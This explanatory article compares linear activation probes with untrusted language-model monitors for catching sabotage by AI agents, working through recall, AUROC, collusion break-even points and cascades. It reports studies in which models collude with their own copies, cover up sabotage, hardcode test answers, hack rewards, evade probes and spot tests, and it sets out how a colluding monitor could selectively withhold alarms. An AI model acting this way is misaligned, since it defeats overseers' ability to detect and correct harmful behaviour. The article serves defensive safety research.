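# Activation probes and untrusted language models as monitors of AI systems

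## Probes and language models as monitors

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that watches another AI system and flags behaviour that looks harmful or deceptive. Developers build monitors in two main ways. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the watched model computes internally, or they give a transcript of the model's work to a second language model and ask how suspicious the work looks.

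A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision, may take thousands of actions a day, such as opening files, running commands, installing packages and changing settings. No engineer can read all of that, so something has to pick out the few actions that a person will look at. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind prototype that reviews the transcripts of coding agents after the fact and passes its findings to people. By June 2026 it had reviewed a million coding tasks. Most of what it flagged came from agents that misread an instruction or tried too hard to finish the job, without hostile intent. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. A simple scan for things like web addresses left 9.2 million, which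 Claude then reviewed. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which monitors flag transcripts and human reviewers judge the flagged ones, generally after the agent has acted.

### The linear probe

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer of the network produces a vector x of numbers called activations, several thousand of them in a large model. Some properties of the text correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors, so a very simple classifier can often detect them.

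McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to find conversations in which a model's output could do serious damage. They began with labelled examples, which the language model GPT-4o had written and graded as high-stakes or low-stakes, and threw out the ambiguous ones. They ran the examples through the model they meant to watch, Llama-3.3-70B, and recorded its activations at layer 31 of 80. Then they fitted probes to tell the two groups apart. The simplest design, the linear probe, has one weight for each number in x and a single offset b:

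score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps the total to a score between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95 and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. Training adjusts w and b until examples with the property score near 1 and the others near 0. The penalty for each example is −log(score) if it has the property and −log(1 − score) if it does not, so a confident mistake is penalized far more than a hesitant one. Training the probe does not change the watched model. For new text, the developer computes the same sum and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe adds almost no computation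 because the watched model already computes the activations.

The developer also has to choose how to pool the token scores into one score for the whole transcript. The simplest way is to take the mean of w·x + b over all tokens and then apply the sigmoid. This suits a property that runs through the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from designs that averaged over every token, with or without weights, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. But the mean can miss a few seconds of sabotage in a long work log. If ten consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 5 before the sigmoid and the rest score 0, the mean is only 0.05. The maximum is 5, but it would also be 5 if a single harmless word happened to score that high.

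Two methods fall between these extremes. One takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which gives 5 for the burst and 0.5 for the stray word. The other uses an exponential moving average, a running score that averages each new token's score with the previous running score. Its peak is just under 5 for the burst and 2.5 for the stray word. More elaborate probes learn which tokens to weigh.

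Probes can also avoid pooling. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) appends a question to the agent's transcript, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for, followed by a prewritten answer, "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. Linear probes score the final token of each version, and the result is the difference between the two scores.

### The text monitor

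A text monitor is a language model that is given a transcript, usually along with the task the user set, and prompted for a suspicion score, often from 0 to 100. In the experiments of Hollinsworth and colleagues, the monitor scores each step of an agent's work after reading everything up to that step. Monitors commonly write the score as a number, but McKenzie and colleagues gave the model two ready-made verdicts, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one low-stakes, and turned the probabilities it assigned to them into a score. Some developers use two calls for long transcripts. In *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), the first call selects the suspicious steps and the second scores only those.

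How well a monitor works depends heavily on what it can read. An action-only monitor sees the agent's commands and sometimes their output. Other monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts, which can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors restricted to actions did much worse than monitors that read the reasoning. The models in that work were small, and in several examples their final answers omitted the hint that had influenced them, although their reasoning discussed it openly. Hollinsworth and colleagues still test action-only monitors because they expect that future models may become harder to monitor through their reasoning. They point to several cases in which developers accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought during training.

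Text monitors vary widely in skill. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one misbehaving and one harmless response, and found that open-source models consistently missed more misbehaviour than proprietary ones. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) describes how a capable model can also exploit the gap in ability between itself and a weak monitor, and act in ways the monitor cannot evaluate.

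So developers want a monitor about as capable as the model it watches. A company that uses its newest model internally often has no other model as capable. Using a rival's model is awkward. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that monitors served by commercial providers did worse than the best open-weight monitors because the providers' systems blocked too many requests. It is therefore unsurprising that Anthropic uses Claude to review Claude's transcripts, even though a monitor of comparable size can double computing costs, as Kramár and colleagues note. Using the watched model or a copy of it as the monitor is called self-monitoring. The broader term "untrusted monitor" covers any text monitor that might itself be misaligned, typically a copy or close relative of the watched model.

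### How to measure a monitor

Suppose an agent takes 10,010 actions in a day, ten of which are sabotage, and reviewers have time for about 100 false alarms. Because reviewers' time is scarce, developers normally run the monitor on transcripts known to be clean and set the threshold so that only the share of harmless actions they can tolerate flagging, here 1%, scores above it. Suppose the monitor then flags nine of the ten acts of sabotage and 100 of the 10,000 harmless actions.

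The monitor's recall, the share of bad actions that it flags, is 90%. Some papers instead report the miss rate, which is 100% minus recall. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags, is 1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on bad actions and on harmless ones, here (90 + 99) / 2 = 94.5%. Ordinary accuracy is useless here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time, though its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. Even with the good monitor, most alarms are false, since only nine of the 109 actions it sends to the reviewers are sabotage.

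AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one bad and one harmless action in which the bad action has the higher score, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The 10 bad actions and 10,000 harmless ones make 100,000 pairs. Suppose the nine acts of sabotage that the monitor caught each score higher than 9,950 of the harmless actions, and the tenth, which is better disguised, scores higher than 5,450. The bad action then has the higher score in 95,000 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95.

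A different monitor might score 500 of the same day's harmless actions above all the sabotage, perhaps because the user really did ask the agent to delete files and change passwords. Every act of sabotage still outscores the other 9,500 harmless actions, so the AUROC is again 0.95. But a threshold that flags only 100 harmless actions now lies above all ten acts of sabotage, so recall is zero. AUROC doesn't reflect this failure because it averages over the entire ranking, including the lower-scoring actions that reviewers never see.

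Real monitors can also have a high AUROC but miss many bad cases at a low false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor caught 55%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, combined activations with features of the wording and reached an AUROC of 0.957, but recall was 64% at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. Part of that loss occurred because the threshold was stricter than intended and flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless cases. In Gao's other example, which used agents that had encountered malicious instructions in the output of their tools, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 bad cases at the 5% setting. The test was small and covered a single model of 7 billion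 parameters, so zero recall should not be taken as typical, but it shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee good recall at the threshold a developer would use.

False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a task of ten harmless actions has a 1 − 0.95^10 = 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm, and a task of twenty has a 64% chance. If an agent takes thousands of actions a day, its developer needs either a very low false alarm rate per action or a single score for the whole task. Lower rates take more data to verify. By Gao's formula, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, and showing that it is below 1% requires at least 299.

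### Why a monitor stays silent

A monitor can give a bad action a low score because it lacks the skill to recognize the problem, is biased, or colludes. Choosing between a probe and a text monitor depends on distinguishing these causes.

When monitors fail, the cause is usually a lack of skill. Ben-Levi and colleagues ran six inexpensive text monitors on transcripts of attacks that other researchers had deliberately made hard to spot, and sorted 1,200 failures by type. The monitor missed the attack altogether in 621 of them, saw only part of it in 34, and identified it but gave it too low a score in 272. In the remaining 273, the monitor described the harmful behaviour in full and then accepted a false innocent explanation, which from outside looks much like covering up. But when the researchers added automatically generated notes on what each command did and whether the task allowed it,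 the monitors got between a fifth and a third of the failures of every type right, as one would expect if they had simply been confused.

Bias is a systematic skew in the monitor's judgement. The most important kind here is self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect by keeping the action fixed and changing only whether it appears in the user's message or in the model's own earlier turn. A biased monitor reports its risk estimate honestly, but the estimate itself has shifted. Khullar and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to have the same causes as collusion, though the consequence is similar.

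A monitor colludes only if it recognises the misbehaviour and knowingly withholds the alarm to help the watched model. Rivera and colleagues trained language models to do this. These are model organisms, meaning models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can test detectors and remedies on them. When one of them was shown advice that would weaken safety research, it wrote in its reasoning that the advice was sabotage and that it would cover this up, and then reported that there was no sabotage.

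The difference affects what a test can reveal. GovAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic check their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions. These checks measure a monitor's skill at detecting such actions, but they can understate self-attribution bias, which Khullar and colleagues found to be strongest when a model judges an action it has just produced. A colluding monitor could also flag every attack it took for a test and not report the others.

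The number of sabotaged items a monitor misses is not enough to establish collusion. Before any training to collude, the ordinary models that Rivera and colleagues started from approved 71–79% of the sabotaged items, because the items were difficult. The researchers therefore counted an approval of sabotage as collusion only when the monitor's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the sabotage. This rule excludes honest failures, but it would miss a monitor that noticed the sabotage and left it out of its reasoning.

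## Why a probe cannot collude, and what can still go wrong

To collude, a monitor must recognise which cases to let pass, for example by detecting that a copy of itself did the work or that the sabotage is real and not part of a test. It also needs a reason to let them pass, such as a goal it shares with the model it monitors, and the ability to give those cases low scores while still flagging others. A monitor that had a reason but couldn't identify the right cases would have to lower its scores for every case, and developers would catch that as soon as they tested it on sabotage they had created.

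A copy of the watched model could plausibly do all of this. It shares the watched model's style, knowledge and any goals that training instilled, and it can write any score. A linear probe is a much less plausible colluder. Its weights w and offset b are fixed after training, so the same activations always receive the same score, in a test or in real use. The probe keeps no record of earlier cases and has no information about what its score is for. Training pushed w and b towards fewer errors, but nothing in the finished formula makes a low score preferable to a high one.

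A probe can still be systematically lenient. Activations may carry information about who wrote a text or whether it looks like a test, and if such a property happens to lower w·x, the probe will underrate every text that has it. This is an ordinary error that developers can look for by testing, since the probe can't pass a test and then score the same activations differently.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a linear probe "has no preferences or goals that an adversarial model could appeal to". White-box tools such as probes use a model's internals, while black-box monitors see only its text. The team had already trained a black-box monitor that covered for copies of itself.

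A watched model can also openly argue with its monitor. Another of FAR.AI's model organisms solved a programming problem by hardcoding the answer to its only test case, then explained at length why a general solution was unnecessary. A weak text monitor, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted this even though its instructions warned about that exact trick. A linear probe has no step at which it weighs an argument, though the argument's text still changes the activations and may move the score.

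Avoiding collusion is only one of FAR.AI's reasons for using probes. Developers may struggle to find a text monitor that is both capable enough and trustworthy. A probe avoids this problem because it relies on the watched model's own understanding. If the model represents what it is doing as deceptive, the probe only has to find that representation. The team expects strategic deception to produce one, because a model that lies selectively and keeps its lies consistent has to keep track of the truth. A reflexive "No" to "Are you misaligned?" might not produce one. Probes may also detect knowledge that never appears in the model's text.

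FAR.AI acknowledges that the same simplicity also limits probes. A linear probe can find only what the model represents linearly, may learn to detect the wrong property, and lacks the broad knowledge that helps a language model with unfamiliar cases. All these failures can happen without an adversary.

### The watched model computes the input

The developer controls w and b, but x comes from the watched model. Researchers have trained models to lower a probe's reading while continuing the behaviour it should detect. The probe is still applying the same weights to different values of x, so it isn't colluding, but the developer sees no alarm, just as if it were.

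FAR.AI thinks ordinary reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce this result. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a model a high reward on its tasks. The reward usually depends on the model's outputs, so there is much less pressure on its internal representations. The model also needs those representations, and suppressing them tends to damage its abilities, while learning entirely new ones is difficult late in training. FAR.AI therefore expects models to learn to evade text monitors more readily than probes, and cites its own reinforcement learning experiments, which found surprisingly little adaptation against probes.

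This is a reasonable argument about what training tends to do. It is less reassuring about a model that could deliberately control its own activations, and it weakens once a developer rewards low probe readings.

### Language models help to make the probe

Language models often write or check the labelled examples used to train probes, as GPT-4o did for McKenzie and colleagues. Hollinsworth and colleagues used language models to write some of their examples and to filter the labels. Two of the models they later probed, Qwen3.5-122B and Nemotron-3 Super, had produced 3% and 0.7% of the training data, respectively.

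An untrusted model that labels a probe's training data could mark one kind of sabotage as harmless. A probe trained on those labels would let that kind of sabotage pass, long after the labelling was done. Only the labelling model would have recognised the sabotage and had a motive to let it through.

Mislabelling a probe's training data is a harder way for a model to help another model than staying silent as a text monitor. The labelling model would have to work out what the data was for and then make the same mistake consistently, because scattered errors only make a probe somewhat worse at everything. It would also have to make these mistakes in advance, in a dataset that people and other models have time to inspect.

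An inspection that measures only the overall error rate could still miss the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, or about 1,200 of 163,016 transcripts, treating the judgement of another language model, Claude Fable 5, as correct. Errors on this scale would hardly matter if they were spread evenly. But the dataset consists of 28 families of examples, none with more than 8,000, and if all the errors fell in one family, at least 15% of its labels would be wrong. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but a developer could check each family separately to rule it out, using people or models from several companies.

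### Probes as training rewards

A developer can use a probe for cheating to train the model as well as to raise alarms. Subtracting the probe's reading from the reward should teach the model not to cheat. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying the insides of models, tested this in November 2026 (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). Booth (2026) described the work in TIME as a promising way to discourage cheating, in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*.

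The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A file contained the exact target, but the model was instructed not to open it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. When training included a penalty based on a probe's reading, the model almost stopped opening the file over about the same number of updates, and by the end it solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly.

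The good behaviour carried over to chess puzzles that were not used in training. On these puzzles, the model trained without a penalty opened the forbidden file 99% of the time, while the models trained with a penalty opened it at most 0.4% of the time. Discarding the attempts that opened the file was less reliable and prevented the cheating in only one of three runs.

The penalty worked, but a low probe reading after such training could mean either that the model has stopped opening the file or that it still opens it and its activations have changed enough for the probe to miss this. Fel and colleagues could tell which had happened because they counted how often the model opened the file. They also tested the probe separately by running the original model's recorded attempts through later versions of the model and applying the original probe to the new activations.

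The probe's balanced accuracy started at 0.98. It fell to 0.57, little better than guessing, in the variant where training could adjust the activations directly through the probe's score. In the variants where the score entered only as a number in the reward, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, which still means that the average error rate rose from 2% to between 10% and 13%.

In a second experiment, which penalized harmful answers, training directly through the probe lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.87 to around 0.6 within 50 updates. After 400 updates on one model, Mistral-7B, it was 0.30, so the probe usually scored harmful answers below safe ones. Using a fixed probe at another layer would not have helped much, because such probes lost accuracy from about the sixth layer upwards. These were single runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

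In both experiments, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model could still detect the information, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97–0.98 on the forbidden file and an AUROC of 0.83–0.87 on harmful answers. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, and so another way to identify bad cases. Goodfire's researchers had these labels, but a developer who had relied on the probe alone would not, and couldn't tell from the absence of alerts that the probe needed replacing.

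It also helps to compute the penalty on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text the trained model writes. In the harmfulness experiment, this left the original probe with an AUROC of about 0.84 and cut the average harmfulness score on a standard set of dangerous requests from 0.70 to 0.01. It also made the models more cautious, and they refused 14–20% of safe requests. With much longer training, their answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an earlier project that used probes to reduce false statements, likewise reported that its probe still worked as a monitor afterwards.

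Others doubt that this will last. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats a long-standing warning that optimizing a model against an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that ordinary reward penalties were enough to shift a small model's representations away from a probe, but that leaving flagged attempts out of training avoided this. This result conflicts with FAR.AI's more reassuring experiments, though it fits the smaller losses that Fel and colleagues saw when the score was only part of the reward.

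Despite these losses, Fel and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the risk of such training rather than avoid it altogether. They also argue that the changes take a few recognisable forms, each of which a suitable new probe can detect. They leave open whether their results hold for the largest models, which Booth estimates are roughly 300 times the size of those they tested.

Even if Goodfire is right, it is fairly clear that once a probe has been used as a reward, a low reading from it is no longer independent evidence that the model behaves well. The developer needs a check that was not used in training, such as a direct count of the bad behaviour. A second probe on the same model may be too similar to the first to work. Fel and colleagues note that milder pressure, such as adjusting rewards or training settings whenever developers observe cheating, can also make a model harder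 to monitor. If a developer keeps changing the training until a probe stops flagging the model, the result may be a model on which the probe no longer works.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) copied the model they wanted to study and trained the copy on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions the studied model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. To use an oracle, a researcher inserts activations at marked places in the oracle's prompt and asks a question in ordinary English.

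This can reveal things that are hard to find by other means. In one test, the studied models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for interpreting activations. The oracle often guessed wrong, and it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

Activation oracles are white-box tools that read activations, but the argument that a linear probe cannot collude doesn't apply to them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, so it could recognise a case much as a text monitor does. An oracle is also a modified copy of the watched model's base, so it may have inherited whatever goals that base has. Because it writes its answers freely, it can report something in one case and omit it in another.

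Some evidence suggests that an oracle can leave out what it has picked up. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to keep a secret word, then trained oracles on those models' activations. Training an oracle on a model with the secret word "moon" made it worse at finding "moon". In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained only on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word.

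A linear probe could still identify the word in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle's answer left it out. As far as anyone can tell, the omission was an accident of training rather than collusion, and the effect was smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret at all. Still, an oracle can have the relevant information and omit it from its answer, which a colluding monitor would need to be able to do.

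Anthropic's natural language autoencoders raise a similar concern. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both models started as copies of the one under study. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

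The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward truthfulness, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. The training should discourage omissions somewhat, because the second model can't easily reconstruct what the first leaves out. But the finished systems recover only 60–80% of the variation in the activations, so a description can omit a good deal and still score as well as the others.

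### How large can a probe be?

The protection against collusion therefore comes from a monitor's simplicity, not from its access to activations. This matters for probes too, because many are no longer linear. For an activation vector of 5,000 numbers, a linear probe has 5,001 adjustable values. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, which would need about 1.3 million adjustable values for the same vector. They tried a small transformer as well, the kind of network that language models use, which compares activations across tokens and layers.

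Larger probes can find patterns that a linear probe misses. Fel and colleagues showed in a toy network that training can leave a property readable only by a nonlinear probe. The benefit was smaller in their language models, where a nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02–0.04 higher than a new linear probe's.

A larger probe's flexibility makes it harder to check than a linear probe. A linear probe adds up the contributions of features, so a feature that lowers the score of one act of sabotage also lowers the score of everything else that shares it, and testers have a fair chance of noticing. A larger probe can learn an exception for one combination of features. An untrusted model that labels the training data might try to teach the probe such an exception.

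To collude on its own account, a probe that has learned a bad exception would still need knowledge of its situation and a preference about the outcome. The small transformer starts with random weights and learns a single task from labelled examples, and that task does not obviously require either. An activation oracle starts with a language model's knowledge and possibly its goals. The starting point therefore probably matters more than the number of parameters, and a fairly small monitor built from a pretrained language model could be more worrying than a larger probe trained from scratch. This is an inference from how developers train the two, and no experiment described here establishes a size at which a probe could collude.

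## How likely must collusion be before the weaker monitor catches more?

A text monitor that outperforms a probe when it is honest loses that advantage if it withholds enough of its alarms. The short calculation of how many it must withhold is only an illustration, because some of the recall figures come from published experiments and the rest are invented.

### The break-even point

Let r_p be the recall of the probe and r_m the recall of an honest text monitor at the same false-positive rate. Let q be the chance that the text monitor withholds its alarm on a bad action it would otherwise have flagged. The text monitor then catches a share (1 − q)r_m of the bad actions. Setting this equal to r_p gives the break-even value:

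q* = 1 − r_p/r_m

The probe catches more than the untrusted model when the probability of collusion is above q*. McKenzie and colleagues measured recall of 43% for the probe and 55% for the language model at a 1% false-positive rate. With these figures, q* is 1 − 0.43/0.55, or about 22%. They are only realistic examples, since they come from detecting high-stakes conversations, not sabotage.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them bad. Each monitor raises about 999 false alarms, which is 1% of the 99,900 harmless actions. The probe catches 43 bad actions, and the text monitor catches 55 if it doesn't collude. If the text monitor withholds 10% of its alarms on bad actions, it catches about 50, still more than the probe. If it withholds 50%, it catches about 28, fewer than the probe.

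Reviewers would have trouble noticing the collusion. At q = 50%, the total number of alarms falls from about 1,054 to about 1,027, and the number of false alarms typically varies by about 30 between such batches by chance alone. Reviewers would confirm fewer cases of sabotage, but that would also happen if the agent sabotaged less often.

The break-even value depends only on the ratio of the two recalls, so it varies widely between probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the model Kimi K3 hidden side tasks and measured how many of its steps each monitor flagged once a side task had begun. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1%, their linear probes 16.4% and their best probe 64.5%. q* is therefore about 75% for the linear probes and 1% for the best probe. The argument that a probe cannot collude is clearest for linear probes, so a developer who relies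 on that argument may give up a lot of recall. There was also less reason to worry about collusion by the text monitor here, since it came from a different company than the agent.

Sometimes q* is negative. In other tests by the same researchers, two models that monitored their own actions caught 42% and 76% of the bad steps, while a probe caught 73% and 92%. If those figures held in real use, the probe would be the better single monitor even if the text monitor were certain to be honest.

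This assumes that the two false-positive rates are actually equal. Gao found that a threshold meant to flag 10% of harmless cases flagged 11.4%, and that on unfamiliar requests a threshold meant to flag at most 5% flagged 1.8%. Errors of this size can change recall enough to change q*. q* also depends on which false-positive rate is chosen. When Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed 5% false positives on Kimi K3, the linear probes caught 45.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol caught 92.0%, which lowers q* from 75% to 51%.

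The break-even value is also based only on averages. A q of 10% could mean that the monitor fails to report one in ten of the bad actions it detects, or that there is a 10% chance it is a committed colluder that reports none of them. Either way, it catches about 50 of the 100 bad actions on average, more than the probe's 43. But in the second case, a developer who could tolerate missing half the sabotage but not all of it might reasonably choose the probe even at a q well below 22%.

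### If either monitor can raise the alarm

A developer can also run both monitors and flag an action if either one flags it. Bad actions then get through only if both monitors fail to flag them. If their errors are independent, recall is

1 − (1 − r_p)(1 − (1 − q)r_m)

With the same figures, recall is about 74% when the text monitor is honest, 59% when it withholds half its alarms and 43% when it withholds all of them. Even a monitor that always colludes cannot cancel the probe's alarms, so recall never falls below that of the probe alone.

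But the two monitors could raise up to twice as many false alarms, 1,998 instead of 999. If reviewers have time for only about 1,000, the developer has to tighten both thresholds until each monitor flags about 0.5% of harmless actions. Suppose this lowers the probe's recall to 35% and the text monitor's to 47%. Together they catch 66% if the text monitor is honest, but only 35% if it always colludes, which is less than the 43% the probe would catch alone if it flagged 1% of harmless actions. With these invented figures, adding the text monitor helps unless it withholds more than about 74% of its alarms.

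Assuming independence is optimistic, because a well-disguised act of sabotage may fool both monitors. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, gives a general formula in which combined recall equals the recall for independent tests minus the covariance of the two results on infected animals. The same formula works for monitors and bad actions. When the two monitors' results overlap as much as possible, an honest text monitor catches everything the probe catches and only 12 more of the 100 bad actions.

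| How the monitors' errors are related | Recall at q = 0 | Recall at q = 50% | Recall at q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 74% | 59% | 43% |
| Correlation of 0.5 on bad actions | 62% | 53% | 43% |
| Honest text monitor catches everything the probe does | 55% | 49% | 43% |

When the probe and the text monitor tend to miss the same cases, an honest text monitor adds less, so collusion can take less away. Overlap in their false alarms helps, because it leaves reviewers fewer separate alarms to read.

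Doctors face the same problem when they repeat a test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data on a stool test for bowel cancer that caught nine of ten cancers the first time. Counting a patient as positive if either of two tests was positive left recall at 90%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first, and raised false positives among 1,299 healthy patients from 129 to 177. If the errors had been independent, recall should have risen to 99%. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but repeating a test is comparable to asking the same model twice. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) similarly found that two reviews by one model caught fewer planted errors than one review each by two different models, though the second model's greater skill may explain part of the gain.

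A probe and a language model might have fewer errors in common. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) combined a language-model judge with a classifier trained on activations to find replies that showed traits such as flattery or invented memories. The judge missed 64 of 225 such replies and the classifier caught 37 of those, which raised recall from 72% to 88%. Their errors were only weakly correlated. But the false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 25%, because the classifier was far less selective. The result may not apply to a probe on the watched model, because the activations came from a small separate model that read the replies, and another language model supplied the labels.

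The table also assumes that the text monitor is equally likely to withhold an alarm whether or not the probe catches the action. A clever colluder would choose which alarms to withhold. If errors are independent, the probe also flags about 24 of the text monitor's 55 catches. The text monitor could report those 24 and withhold the other 31, so that it appears to work but catches nothing the probe misses. It would have to predict the probe's scores to do this, which is a good reason to keep the scores and the probe's training data away from it.

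### Collusion in a cascade

Running a large text monitor on every action is expensive, so a developer may prefer a cascade, in which the probe sends only its uncertain cases to the text monitor. Suppose the probe flags a share a of the bad actions outright and sends a share m to the text monitor, whose honest recall on them is r. The probe dismisses the rest. The cascade then catches

a + m(1 − q)r

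A probe might catch 43 of 100 bad actions on its own. In the cascade, it flags only the 20 it scores highest and sends 50 more to the text monitor. An honest text monitor catches 70% of those 50, so the cascade catches 20 + 35 = 55. The text monitor can reach this higher recall because it sees few harmless actions, so it can use a looser threshold without raising more false alarms overall. If the text monitor withholds half its alarms, the cascade catches 37.5 on average. If it withholds all of them, the cascade catches 20, fewer than half as many as the probe alone.

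The probe alone would have flagged 23 of the 50 bad actions that it passes to the text monitor in the cascade. The text monitor can dismiss all of these. With these numbers, the cascade becomes worse than the probe alone once q exceeds about 34%. In general, the break-even value of q is 1 − (r_p − a)/(mr), so a developer can make the cascade safer by having the probe flag more cases outright.

The text monitor's recall on all bad actions is a poor guide to r. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the cases the first missed. Bad actions that a probe scores low may likewise be harder for a text monitor to catch. Even an honest text monitor can do harm if it is weak: one that McKenzie and colleagues tried made the cascade much worse than the probe alone.

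Much depends on how the developer combines the probe's score with the text monitor's. McKenzie and colleagues tried averaging the two, using the text monitor's score in place of the probe's, and taking the higher one. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.6, the probe gives an act of sabotage 0.8, and a colluding text monitor gives it 0. The average is 0.4 and the replacement score is 0, so neither raises an alarm. Taking the higher score gives 0.8, which does. Averaging worked most consistently in their experiments, but those experiments did not include a monitor that was trying to hide anything.

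Taking the higher score means that the text monitor can no longer clear the probe's false alarms, and clearing them may be the main reason for having it. Many medical programmes are designed so that a second test can overrule the first. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes this arrangement, in which the combined sensitivity is the product of the two tests' sensitivities. A first test with a sensitivity of 95% followed by one with 80% catches 76% of cases. In a cascade built this way, the probe flags nothing outright, so a is zero. A text monitor that withheld half its alarms would cut the 76% to 38%, and one that always colluded would cut it to zero.

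### Why q is hard to estimate

A developer who tests the text monitor on known sabotage measures only the product (1 − q)r_m. A recall of 55% could come from an honest monitor that catches 55%, or from one that recognises 70% and withholds about a fifth of its alarms. The developer could still choose between the monitors without telling these cases apart if the product were the same in real use, but a colluding monitor has a strong incentive to behave differently there than in tests.

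If the monitor recognises constructed attacks as tests, it could flag 299 out of 299 and q could still have any value in real use, including 100%. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues more broadly that developers cannot trust evaluations to show a model's true dispositions unless they can reliably detect deception. The problem may be growing. According to miclchen's summary in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

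More realistic tests help, but they have to be very good. Suppose a monitor with an honest recall of 55% recognises 90% of the tests and withholds every alarm on the rest, so its measured recall is 49.5%. In a test of 300 attacks, chance typically moves measured recall by about 3 percentage points, so the 5.5-point drop would be hard to distinguish from chance even if the developer knew the honest figure. In real use, the same monitor might withhold nearly every alarm.

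The probe offers another way to check for collusion. If reviewers confirm the 43 bad actions that the probe flagged, and the two monitors' errors are independent, an honest text monitor with a recall of 55% should have flagged about 24 of them. If it flagged only 12, something is wrong, though the cause could be that real sabotage is harder for it to detect than the test cases were. If it flagged 18 or 19, the average at the break-even value of 22%, the shortfall could easily be chance. A developer may also never have 43 confirmed cases.

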